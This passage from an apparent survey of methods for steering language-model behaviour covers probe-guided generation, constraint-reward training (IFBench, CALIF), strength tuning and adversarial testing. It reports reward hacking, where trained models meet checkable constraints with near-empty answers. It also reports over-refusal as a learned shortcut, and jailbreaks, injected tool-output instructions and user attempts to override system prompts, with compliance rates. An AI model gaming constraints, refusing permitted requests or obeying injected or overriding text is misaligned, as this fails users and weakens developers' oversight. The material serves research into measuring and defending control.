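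To test whether activations contain information about the outcome, the researchers stopped responses after each sentence and generated ten completions from each point to estimate the probability of the behaviour. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that takes an activation as input, to predict this probability. The probes identified the more likely outcome with 64% to 91% accuracy, depending on the model and behaviour. Probes trained only on final answers were much less accurate on earlier reasoning.

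Future Probe Controlled Generation steers the model without editing its activations. The model generates several candidates for the next sentence, the probe scores each one, and the software keeps the candidate with the highest or lowest predicted probability of the behaviour. This resembles the blockwise controlled decoding in the previous section, but uses a probe on the model's activations instead of a separate value function. The table gives the percentage of responses that show each of two of the six behaviours: siding with a user whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, and obeying an instruction hidden in the material the model was supposed to process.

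| Model | Sides with user: lowered / unsteered / raised | Obeys hidden instruction: lowered / unsteered / raised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13.8 / 69.7 / 93.9 | 28.2 / 61.6 / 82.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3 / 69.8 / 88.0 | 72.7 / 79.3 / 87.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43.2 / 58.5 / 86.7 | 58.0 / 85.3 / 94.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 39.8 / 66.0 / 88.2 | 77.7 / 86.0 / 92.7 |

The smallest model, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, was the easiest to steer. QwQ-32B, which Alibaba trained with reinforcement learning, still followed 77.7% of hidden instructions when steered not to. As with best-of-N, selection has little effect when the candidates are nearly the same.

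Difference-in-means vectors were often stronger on the two largest models but less dependable. On gpt-oss-20b, they almost always broke the output for three of the six behaviours, while selecting sentences still worked. Selecting sentences usually kept answers in the required format, but 15% of responses had to be discarded when it was used to raise sycophancy in the smallest model.

The method takes a lot of compute to set up. Labelling one 50-sentence response takes 500 completions, and the researchers labelled ten responses to each of 100 training prompts for every behaviour. Once the probe is trained, each sentence of output requires generating several candidates.

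### When to choose activation steering over an instruction

Most users of commercial models cannot edit activations. Sentence selection only requires reading them, but hosting companies rarely allow that either.

Even for someone with access to the model's activations, a trained vector takes more preparation than an instruction. An instruction needs no examples, while a vector took 72 pairs of answers per concept in the RePS experiments, plus a search for the right layer, training settings and strength. During generation the vector takes less computation because it requires only one small addition per token, whereas AxBench-style instructions average 93 tokens, according to *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. This saving justifies the preparation mainly when an attribute applies to many requests. A developer can also switch a vector off or change its strength instantly, without retraining.

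Precision is harder to judge. A vector can be adjusted continuously through *s*, while an instruction relies on words such as "slightly", but increasing *s* eventually damages the answer, as the next section explains. Ostermann and colleagues rate activation steering as good at changing one behaviour without disturbing others, but in the tests by Adarsh and colleagues described earlier, steering vectors usually shifted unrelated properties such as formality. AxBench would miss most such shifts because, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* points out, it checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following. Xu and colleagues compared broad and exact goals and found that instructions are far better for exact ones, such as including a particular word.

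It makes sense to try an instruction first for anything that is easy to put into words. Activation steering is worth the extra work when a developer controls the model and instructions have measurably failed. This is most likely for broad tendencies such as truthfulness or personality, or for a fixed combination of attributes that justifies training gates.

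## Setting the strength: control against answer quality

Most of the methods so far have a strength setting that someone has to choose, and past some point a stronger setting makes answers worse. A higher decoding strength *λ* raises the KL divergence from the reference model, and LambdaMix offers a range of compromises from which the developer still has to choose. To find the point where the harm from more control outweighs the benefit, a developer has to measure both the attribute and response quality, meaning how well a response answers the underlying request. Constraints that a program can check are a good place to start, because control can then be measured with almost no error.

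### Training on checkable constraints

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues introduced the benchmark IFBench in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) because many models had overfitted to the 25 kinds of constraint in IFEval. Ai2 later compared frontier models on it. IFBench adds 58 new kinds, such as including exactly *N* numbers or keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and attaches them to 300 requests. A short Python function checks each kind. The strict score counts only responses that pass as written, while the loose score also counts those that pass after the software removes an opening or closing line or some of the formatting.

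The same kind of function can supply a training reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added constraints to ordinary instructions and trained with GRPO, rewarding responses that met the constraints. They kept IFBench's constraints out of training. The IFBench score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. But its score on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

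This is reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing more of what the reward was meant to encourage. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt was a maths problem about discounts in a flower shop, with added requirements for length, keywords and highlighted text. The trained model kept repeating the keywords in bold instead of solving the problem.

### Meeting the constraint without answering

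Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* that frontier models also do this. They had three strong language models rate IFBench responses from 1 to 10 on how well they answered the request alone. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one request with a substantial explanation and scored 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it returned only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and scored 2.00, yet IFBench counts that response as a success.

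All the models in this comparison answered plain requests well and did worse with a constraint added. The largest drops were among the models that best satisfied the constraints. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because a judge that rates a response against the request alone can mark it down for oddities the constraint required. The five-number response was avoidable, though, because a full explanation can also contain five numbers.

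Yoon and colleagues then looked for the effect of training by comparing three pairs of released OLMo 3 checkpoints. Each pair had one checkpoint from after DPO and one from after the RLVR stage that followed. In every pair, the RLVR checkpoint met more constraints and gave worse answers. The RLVR stage also covered other tasks, so the comparison cannot show that the constraint reward was responsible.

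Yoon and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. They trained the same Tülu 3 model, along with Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with reasoning on and off, on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. On average across these five settings, constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96, with a decline in every setting.

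Answer quality fell even on prompts that the model passed both before and after training, by 1.26 points on average. On prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, it fell by 2.05. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function, with no word used more than five times. Before training, Qwen3's explanation met the constraint and scored 7. After training, its whole response was "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1.

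### What the reward leaves out

Bayes' rule shows what is missing. Write *x* for the request, *c* for the constraints and *y* for the response. The probability of a response given both the request and the constraints is

$$p(y \mid x, c) = \frac{p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)}{p(c \mid x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every response, so only the two factors in the numerator affect how responses compare. The first, *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*), is the chance that the response meets the constraints, which the program measures. The second, *p*(*y* | *x*), is how likely the response would be for the same request without constraints. The reward omits this second factor, so "config" gets the same reward as a full explanation.

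The omission would do little harm at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, but actual training reinforces whatever succeeds most often. A short answer has fewer chances to break a rule, which probably gives empty answers an advantage. The response lengths fit this explanation. Qwen3 1.7B's average response without reasoning shrank from 485 tokens to 152.

A larger KL penalty does not solve the problem, because it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones. Yoon and colleagues used a *β* of 0.001 in their main experiment. Raising it to 0.05 kept Qwen3 1.7B's quality at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22% to 23.00%.

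The obvious remedy is to put the missing factor back. Yoon and colleagues estimate it with the average log probability of the response's tokens under the reference model, leaving the constraints out of the prompt:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

For Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary training on constraints lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, which means the geometric mean token probability fell from 22% to 0.3%.

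But a likely response can still be a bad one. When Yoon and colleagues added a bonus of up to 0.1 that grew with ℓ(*y*), the model learned to repeat itself, because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs. Responses grew to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91, lower than with no bonus.

### CALIF's three regions

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), rewards responses whose likelihood falls within a normal range. Before training begins, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The average log probabilities of these two responses, both computed without the constraints in the prompt, are ℓ<sub>0</sub> and ℓ<sub>1</sub>. They set the limits for that prompt. If *r* is the share of constraints that a new response meets, its reward is:

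| Likelihood of the new response | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ<sub>0</sub> | *r* | It may answer the request less well than the starting model did |
| From ℓ<sub>0</sub> to ℓ<sub>1</sub> | *r* + 0.1, if it meets any constraint | It resembles a normal answer |
| Above ℓ<sub>1</sub> | 0 | It may be repetitive |

If ℓ<sub>0</sub> happens to be higher than ℓ<sub>1</sub>, there is no bonus, and only the upper limit applies.

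Suppose the limits are −1.5 and −0.8 and the prompt has one constraint, which every response meets. A full explanation at −1.1 gets a reward of 1.1, a one-word answer at −6 gets 1, and a repetitive answer at −0.5 gets 0. GRPO magnifies the 0.1 bonus, as it did L1's length penalties. If four responses all comply and two of them get the bonus, GRPO gives those two a score of +1 and the other two −1. This may help explain why constraint satisfaction rose and quality stayed near its starting level at every bonus size from 0.001 to 1.

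Yoon and colleagues tested both limits on Qwen3 1.7B without reasoning:

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Response quality | Average log probability | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22% | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward only | 41.44% | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Bonus that grows with likelihood | 36.78% | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
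| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

Without the lower limit the model went back to nearly empty answers, and without the upper limit its answers became longer and worse.

Averaged over all five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction by 7.7 points to 34.64%, compared with a gain of 18 points under ordinary training. It left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. Many of the extra passes under ordinary training came with poor answers, so losing some of them mattered little. Where CALIF turned a failure into a pass, quality fell by only 0.28. On three other benchmarks, whose criteria cover both the constraints and the answer, CALIF improved 40 of 45 scores over the starting models, compared with 14 for ordinary training.

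Rewarding answer quality with a separate reward model also weakens control. Pyatkin and colleagues gave compliant responses an extra 1 if a general reward model scored them above a threshold, and subtracted 0.5 if it didn't. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30%, leaving 4.5 of the original 19 points of improvement. In Yoon and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen3 4B with reasoning, using a larger model as judge produced better answers than CALIF (5.32 against 4.95) but lower constraint satisfaction (41.0% against 43.3%). CALIF's practical advantage is that it needs only one more pass through the reference model for each response, instead of a judge.

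### When the checker is a language model

For attributes that no program can check, developers increasingly have a language model grade each response against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. Three stronger models that were not used in training then checked the grader's decisions.

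With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the model was increasingly given credit it did not deserve. Among the newly credited medical criteria, the share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger grader, gpt-oss-120b, this share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better grader can't make up for an incomplete rubric, though. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. The independent judge in the earlier measuring procedure should therefore rate answers without the rubric.

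### Why a little steering is cheap

Steering vectors have the same trade-off, and there the strength *s* can be changed in small steps, so researchers have been able to work out its shape. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) measure the steered behaviour with a score *B*, the share of responses that show it minus the share that don't. They measure helpfulness, *H*, as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Their theory makes three main assumptions:

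1. The change that steering causes in the last layer's activations grows in proportion to *s*.
2. That change favours every response with the behaviour over every response without it, by at least a fixed margin.
3. On unrelated questions, the change is random with respect to the leading candidate answers, so it raises some wrong answers and lowers others.

If *B*<sub>0</sub> and *H*<sub>0</sub> are the values without steering, then

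$$B(s) \ge \tanh\!\big(a s + \operatorname{artanh} B_0\big), \qquad H(s) \le \frac{H_0}{H_0 + (1-H_0)\,k\,\big(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2 s^2\big)}$$

Here *a* reflects how well the vector separates the two kinds of response, *b* reflects how much noise it adds elsewhere, and *k* is a constant between 0 and 1 that loosens the second bound. That bound holds only with high probability, because the noise is random.

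The tanh curve is nearly straight in the middle, so the behaviour increases roughly linearly until most responses show it. The loss in answer quality is quadratic because random changes mostly cancel out when they are small. Suppose two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises one's logit by 0.4 and lowers the other's by 0.4. Their weights are multiplied by 1.49 and 0.67, which average 1.08, so their combined weight rises by 8%. With changes of 0.8 it rises by 34%, about four times as much.

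The formula for *H* is an upper limit, so it proves that strong steering does damage but not that weak steering is safe. Wolf and colleagues rely on experiments to support the second claim. They steered the base version of Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist responses, and the RLHF-trained chat version toward them. In all four cases, a strength of 2.5 was enough to move *B* from negative to positive, while accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions fell only moderately. Coding ability also peaked near zero strength and fell along a similar curve.

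The theory predicts the shape of the curves better than it predicts the right strength. Wolf and colleagues estimated *a* at 0.1 to 0.4 from the model's activations, but fitting the formula to the measured behaviour gave 0.5 to 3. A developer still has to run the model at several strengths to find the right one.

### What happens at high strength

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It studies difference-in-means vectors in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. Such a model is at the lowest point of its loss curve, where the curve is flat, so a small push in any direction raises the loss only slightly. The loss rises as *s*² times half the variance of the logit changes, the same quantity that MISVO uses as its penalty.

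The quadratic rule stops applying at strengths far from zero. A language model rescales its activations before using them, so a very large vector overwhelms the prompt, and the output becomes the same whatever the user asked. The loss then levels off at a high value. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found both the quadratic curve near zero and the plateau in experiments on eleven models, including instruction-tuned ones.

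They also found that increasing the strength first makes most words related to the target more likely, then makes them less likely as probability concentrates on a few words. This suggests a useful middle range, strong enough to bring out the topic but not so strong that the vocabulary narrows to those few words. The range varies with the prompt, so one fixed strength will be too weak for some prompts and too strong for others.

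The pattern also holds for methods other than steering vectors. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scaled vectors, low-rank adapters and direct weight changes up and down in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B models. With all three, the preference for the target grew linearly at first and then flattened, while the ability to produce a valid answer was highest near zero strength. They suggest this happens because large edits push activations outside the region that later layers learned to handle.

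Very high strengths can weaken even the target attribute. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the attribute usually peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

### An illustrative calculation

The example below uses invented numbers to show how to find the best strength from the two curves. It assumes that Wolf and colleagues' bounds are exact, with *k* = 1 and both *a* and *b* set to 0.5, which is within the ranges fitted to Llama 2. Without steering, a quarter of responses have the attribute (*B*<sub>0</sub> = −0.5) and the model answers 80% of unrelated questions correctly.

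| Strength *s* | Responses with the attribute | Correct answers | Points of attribute gained per point of accuracy lost, since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 80.0% | – |
| 1 | 47.5% | 78.0% | 11.5 |
| 2 | 71.1% | 72.7% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 87.0% | 65.3% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 94.8% | 57.1% | 0.95 |
| 5 | 98.0% | 49.2% | 0.4 |

The first increase in strength raises the attribute much more than it lowers accuracy, but the last lowers accuracy more than it raises the attribute. If a point of the attribute is worth as much as a point of accuracy, the best strength is about 3.4, where 91% of responses have the attribute and 62% of answers are correct. If accuracy matters twice as much, the best strength falls to about 2.6. A developer who needs at least 72% accuracy can go up to 2.1, where 73% of responses have the attribute. The curves show the trade-off at each strength, but choosing one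 requires deciding how much accuracy to give up for the attribute.

### Choosing a setting

With a real model, the two curves are measured, and the same procedure works for *s*, *λ*, preference weights or the size of a training reward.

1. Sweep the strength, starting from zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest value before output visibly breaks down, and searching only below it. For vectors, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tried whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, then steps of 0.1 around the best one.

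2. Plot the attribute score against response quality, with one point per setting and an error bar on each. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* computes its intervals by resampling the tested concepts 5,000 times. If the intervals of two neighbouring settings overlap heavily, the weaker one is the safer choice.

3. Discard every dominated setting, meaning one that some other setting matches or beats on both measures. In the table for Qwen3 1.7B, CALIF dominates the untrained model, and the plain constraint reward dominates the bonus that grows with likelihood. Neither CALIF nor the plain constraint reward dominates the other, so choosing between them depends on priorities.

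4. Choose among the remaining settings by a rule fixed in advance. Subbiah and colleagues took the setting with the strongest trait among those that scored at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Earlier work had generally accepted 50, which let through more repetitive text.

5. Report the result on prompts that played no part in the choice, since the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) splits 16 text openings into five groups, chooses the strength on four groups and scores it on the fifth, then repeats this until each group has served as the test. It is also worth reporting the scores at nearby strengths. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that tuning the strength separately for each concept, as most studies do, can hide how sensitive a method is to this choice.

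6. Use prompts like the ones the model will face. Subbiah and colleagues tuned 36 style vectors on short general questions and then had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters write summaries and emails. Many styles came through much more weakly, although a tweet-like style became stronger.

### When the trade-off is avoidable

Developers can sometimes improve control without giving up quality, and tuning the strength is then the wrong remedy. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) studied one such case in *The Format Tax*. They asked six open models to answer maths, science and logic questions in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. All six became less accurate on average, with Qwen3 8B losing 6.6 percentage points. Most of the loss appeared as soon as the prompt asked for a format. People usually attribute the loss to software that blocks any token that would break the format, but most of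 it occurred without that software.

The accuracy loss largely disappeared when the model answered freely first and put its answer into the required format in a second pass. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Three newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, had little or no loss to begin with when the format was requested only in the prompt, so the trade-off was a weakness of particular models and not inherent to the task.

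Other requests conflict with a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice. A recipe has to repeat words such as "the" and "add", so any response that follows the rule will be a strange recipe. Another of their examples is a one-sentence summary in which each word begins with the next letter of the alphabet. Constraints can also make each other harder to follow. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses the term "soft conflicts" for pairs of instructions that do not contradict each other but that models rarely follow together.

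A developer can often tell these cases apart by sampling many responses and looking for one that scores well on both measures. Qwen3 had produced a good compliant answer for the Python explanation before training, so the fall to "config" was avoidable. If hundreds of attempts yield nothing good, the problem may be the request itself, but the model may also lack the skill, which the developer can check by trying a stronger model or a human writer. When the conflict is real, the developer can relax the constraint or ask the user which part matters more.

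## Testing control under adversarial prompts

A setting that works on ordinary requests can still fail when a user tries to undo it. For example, an airline might tell its customer-service bot to stay formal and discuss only travel, and a customer might try to make it break both rules. Text written for this purpose is an adversarial prompt. When the user wants something the model's safety training forbids, people usually call the prompt a jailbreak.

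### Defining the test

The result of an adversarial test means little unless readers know which attribute was tested, what the adversary could see and change, how much effort the adversary was allowed, and what counted as failure.

The attribute needs a score, as in any other test of control. Access depends on who the adversary is:

| Adversary | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| User of a chat product | The model's replies | Their own messages |
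| Author of a web page or file that the model reads | Usually nothing | The text of that page or file |
| Researcher with a copy of the model | The replies and all internal computations | The input, tuned with the help of those computations |
| Anyone who runs the model and its steering software | Everything | The steering itself |

No setting survives the last adversary, who can simply switch it off. Tests therefore concentrate on the other three.

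An adversary's effort can range from one fixed message to a long automated search. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) let one adversary revise its text up to eight times per attribute after seeing the replies, and trained another for 40 steps of reinforcement learning. They attacked each steering method at the strength they had chosen beforehand as its best balance of attribute and fluency. Otherwise, a method could look robust only because its strength was set so high that it damaged ordinary answers.

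Failure is the hardest of the four to define, because an attack can remove the attribute and ruin the answer at the same time. Castillo and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it removes the attribute and leaves a usable reply. If an attack removes the formal tone from 60 of 100 answers but turns 45 of those into gibberish, it succeeds in 15 cases by this definition, although the formality score alone would give 60. If the adversary is the user, the gibberish harms nobody else. If the adversary wrote a web page that the model read on the user's behalf, the user loses the answer, and the developer should count those 45 cases as a separate kind of harm.

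Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, show that broken text can badly distort a compliance score. They used steering vectors to make a model obey its system prompt and a program to check whether it did. With one vector, the program reported 27.6% compliance, but 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops. They now score only intact responses. This score can also mislead if few responses are intact, so it should be reported with the share of broken ones.

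Testers should count refusals separately, because a model that refuses every request that conflicts with a rule never breaks a ban on certain words but is useless to an honest customer who makes such a request by accident. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), an OpenAI paper on training models to resolve such conflicts, lists excessive refusal among the shortcuts that models can learn. It also warns that a model may seem to have sided with the user when it would have failed to follow the instruction anyway. To tell these apart, a tester has to run the same instruction without the conflicting request.

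### Retained control

*Retained control* is the share of the attribute score that survives the attack:

$$\text{retained control} = \frac{\text{attribute score under attack}}{\text{attribute score without attack}}$$

This ratio on its own favours methods that hardly work. In the invented example below, the attribute score runs from 0 to 2, and the unsteered model scores 0.20 because some of its answers have the attribute even without steering.

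| Method | Without attack | Under attack | Retained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong steering | 1.60 | 0.80 | 50% |
| Weak steering | 0.24 | 0.22 | 92% |

The weak method retains more, but it added only 0.04 to begin with. Under attack, the strong method still produces almost four times as much of the attribute. A reader needs both scores, and preferably the unsteered score too.

Castillo and colleagues found that several steering methods seemed to resist attack on a fine-tuned version of Pythia 2.8B, an older open model. Some retained more than 100% of their steering effect, mostly because they had barely steered the model in the first place. When the effects before and after an attack are both small and noisy, their ratio is unreliable. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the successfully steered concepts each attack broke.

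Counting the concepts an adversary breaks can reveal losses that an average hides. The same Pythia model, when trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt, retained 69% of its concept score against the adversary trained with reinforcement learning, but that adversary still broke 21 of the 47 concepts that had been working. A developer who needs a particular rule to hold should check the result for that rule.

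### When a user contradicts the system prompt

The most common test of instruction following puts one requirement in the system prompt and an incompatible one in the user's message. Someone has to decide which one the model should follow. OpenAI trains its models to give system messages the highest priority, followed by developer messages, user messages, and the output of tools such as web search. The models are trained to follow a lower-priority instruction only if it doesn't conflict with a higher-priority one.

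Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested eight open instruction-tuned models on 41 pairs of incompatible requirements, such as JSON versus plain prose or formal versus casual tone. They ran each pair both ways round and checked the responses with programs. Given only one requirement, every model complied at least 94% of the time. Given both, compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96% for the best model. The models could follow each instruction alone, so the spread comes from how they resolve the conflict.

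A further comparison put both requirements in the user's message. If the system prompt carries authority, a model should favor a requirement more often when it is in the system prompt than when both come from the user. Moving a requirement into the system prompt made Gemma 4 31B favor it 45 percentage points more often, but Llama 3.1 8B favored it 29 points less often and Llama 3.3 70B 26 points less often.

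The study also varied the wording of the system and user prompts. Both Llama models obeyed the system prompt at most 2% of the time under the most openly adversarial of five user wordings, while Gemma 4 31B's compliance stayed high with every combination of wordings. A more authoritative system prompt raised compliance by 27 points on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open reasoning model, but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

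*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 configurations of commercial and open models, five times each. When a user contradicted the system prompt, the models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. Commercial models averaged 88.7% and open ones 78.6%. GPT-5.4 reached 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and Qwen3 235B 60.4%. On matching requests without a conflict, the average was 96.6%, so ordinary mistakes explain only a small part of the failures.

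The benchmark also covers instructions hidden in the output of a tool, where the adversary is whoever wrote the text. The average there was 69.6%, and the two results do not always go together: Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users but 61.2% against tool output. The type of requirement mattered as well. These are averages over all 32 configurations, in percent:

| Requirement | User contradicts system prompt | Tool output contains the instruction |
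|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and opinions | 93.8 | – |
| Permitted targets and settings for tools | 91.5 | 76.7 |
| Language, wording and format | 84.5 | 49.8 |
| Accurate and complete reporting | 84.5 | 66.7 |
| Keeping information private | 82.0 | 80.3 |
| Which tools the model may use | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Completing the user's task | – | 66.6 |

Control over language and format, two of the attributes people most often want to set, was the least robust to text from tools. McCauley and colleagues don't suggest a cause, but one possibility is that developers train harder against leaks and unauthorised actions because a reply in the wrong language does less damage.

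The wording of the rule made a large difference. When requests directly conflicted with the rule, models followed a plain version 78.3% of the time. Adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal and scored 85.0%, but to pass, a response had to both follow the rule and give that refusal, so the drop does not show that models broke the rule more often. Between the second and third versions, DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 88.6% to 41.1%, while Qwen3 235B rose from 70.6% to 82.0%.

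Average compliance with the rules was slightly lower when a request only implied something forbidden (83.1%) than when it challenged a rule directly (85.8%). Grok 4.20's compliance dropped from 96.3% on direct challenges to 86.3% on implied ones. A test that contains only direct challenges would miss this drop.

Both studies tested weak adversaries, which sent fixed messages and had only a single turn. A rule that fails 15.4% of the time has an 81% chance of failing at least once in ten independent attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since some rules hold almost always and others almost never, but persistence must help to some extent. An adversary who can learn from the replies does far more damage. Castillo and colleagues let the adversary revise its text eight times, and steering by prompt retained 26% of its score on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and 19% on SmolLM3 3B. A control channel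 built in during pretraining, covered in the next section, retained 92%.

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built tests from the system prompts of real chatbots. They found that the then-new reasoning models from OpenAI and DeepSeek improved on earlier models, but unevenly.

### Steering vectors under attack

A steering vector is harder for a user to remove than a style instruction, because the software adds it after the user's message arrives. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) attributes the difference to access. A style instruction sits in the same text as the user's messages, where a later instruction can contradict it, but the user's text cannot directly change a vector. The text can still influence the vector's effect, because it helps shape the activations to which the software adds the vector. Tests therefore need to measure how much protection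 a steering vector gives.

Wu and colleagues measured suppression by using their RePS vectors to keep a concept out of the answers and comparing the results with those from a system prompt that forbade the concept. Their suppression score is AxBench's overall score with the concept rating reversed, so avoiding the concept raises the score.

In ordinary use, as mentioned earlier, prompting did better, with 1.297 against 1.035 on Gemma 3 12B. For the adversarial test the researchers switched to 20 rules that a program can check, similar to those in IFEval, and users explicitly tried to override the system prompt. The order reversed:

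| Defence | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction placed before the user's message | 0.427 | 0.275 |
| Instruction placed after the user's message | 0.171 | 0.135 |
| Vector, ordinary training | 0.728 | 0.700 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.870 | 0.734 |

The RePS vector scored about twice as high as the better prompt on the 12B model and 2.7 times as high on the 27B model. The two tests used different concepts, so dividing one score by the other would not measure how much control was retained. The scores also combine the attribute with answer quality, so a low score could mean either that the forbidden concept came back or that the answer got worse.

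Wu and colleagues observe that the attack worked better on larger models, and suggest that a model that follows instructions well also follows the instruction to ignore its system prompt. That would explain why the prompts became less effective between 12B and 27B. But the RePS vector did too, so some of the decline may have another cause. The choice of layer also made a big difference, with the RePS vector on Gemma 2 9B scoring 0.952 at layer 20 and 0.518 at layer 31.

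A second adversary could send very long messages. On Gemma 3 12B, the vector again resisted the attack much better than an instruction placed before the user's message, but an instruction placed after the message did about as well as the vector. That placement had been the weakest defence against users who tried to override the rule, so a developer who tested only one of these attacks would draw the wrong conclusion about where to put the instruction. Placing it last also made the model more likely to reveal its system prompt.

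Steering vectors can also strengthen a system prompt instead of replacing it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the model that nearly always followed the user over the system prompt, Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on the activations to predict which of the two the model would follow before it generated a word. The probe was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the pair of conflicting requirements and their wording. They then built a steering vector by averaging the directions found by four probes, each trained on one pair of requirements. On those four pairs, the vector raised the share of intact responses that obeyed the system prompt from 13.2% to 53.0%.

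The gain was uneven, and in two of the eight test conditions the model still almost never obeyed. Accurate prediction did not guarantee good steering, since the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached only 15.6%. Some responses were also wrongly counted as successes. In one case, the system prompt asked for the present tense and the user asked for the past. The steered response, on saving money, used the future tense to tell the user that nothing would help, but the program counted it as present tense because it found no past-tense verbs.

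Steering can also unintentionally weaken a model's defences. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* tested five activation methods for making models refuse fewer harmless questions, on instruction-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. The steered models stayed fluent and still refused plainly harmful requests, so they passed the usual checks. But all five methods made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the training was explicitly designed to preserve refusals. Similarly, steering models to rely more on supplied documents made them more vulnerable to irrelevant or misleading text. Adversarial tests should therefore cover the attributes that ought to stay fixed as well as the one being steered.

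### Preference training compared with steering

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) suggests that DPO is more robust than activation steering for safety, although the RePS results might suggest that steering is generally the more robust choice. The paper compares DPO with three kinds of steering, giving each method the same amount of safety data. Contrastive activation addition is a difference-in-means method, probe steering takes its direction from a classifier, and flow steering learns a more flexible transformation of the activations. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B and 14B and Llama 3.1 8B.

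The researchers used two fixed, single-message jailbreaks, and a language model judged whether each response complied with the harmful request. They also counted refusals of harmless requests. They then fine-tuned the models on Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary, harmless instructions, and reran the tests without repeating the DPO training or recomputing the vectors. Each cell gives the percentages before and after this fine-tuning, averaged over the three models. Lower percentages are better.

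| Method | Complied, jailbreak A | Complied, jailbreak B | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1 / 73.5 | 28.8 / 39.4 | 20.5 / 16.9 |
| DPO | 2.7 / 43.6 | 1.7 / 14.9 | 27.7 / 17.5 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 40.7 / 73.9 | 29.1 / 39.8 | 21.7 / 16.4 |
| Probe steering | 40.9 / 73.5 | 28.9 / 39.1 | 20.3 / 16.4 |
| Flow steering | 30.8 / 60.2 | 19.8 / 35.8 | 28.1 / 30.8 |

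DPO resisted attacks best both before and after the fine-tuning. The two simple vector methods gave almost no protection. Their rates of harmless refusal also barely differed from the untreated model's, which suggests that they had little effect on refusal even without an attack. As in the weak-steering case from the invented example, they added hardly any control that could be retained under attack.

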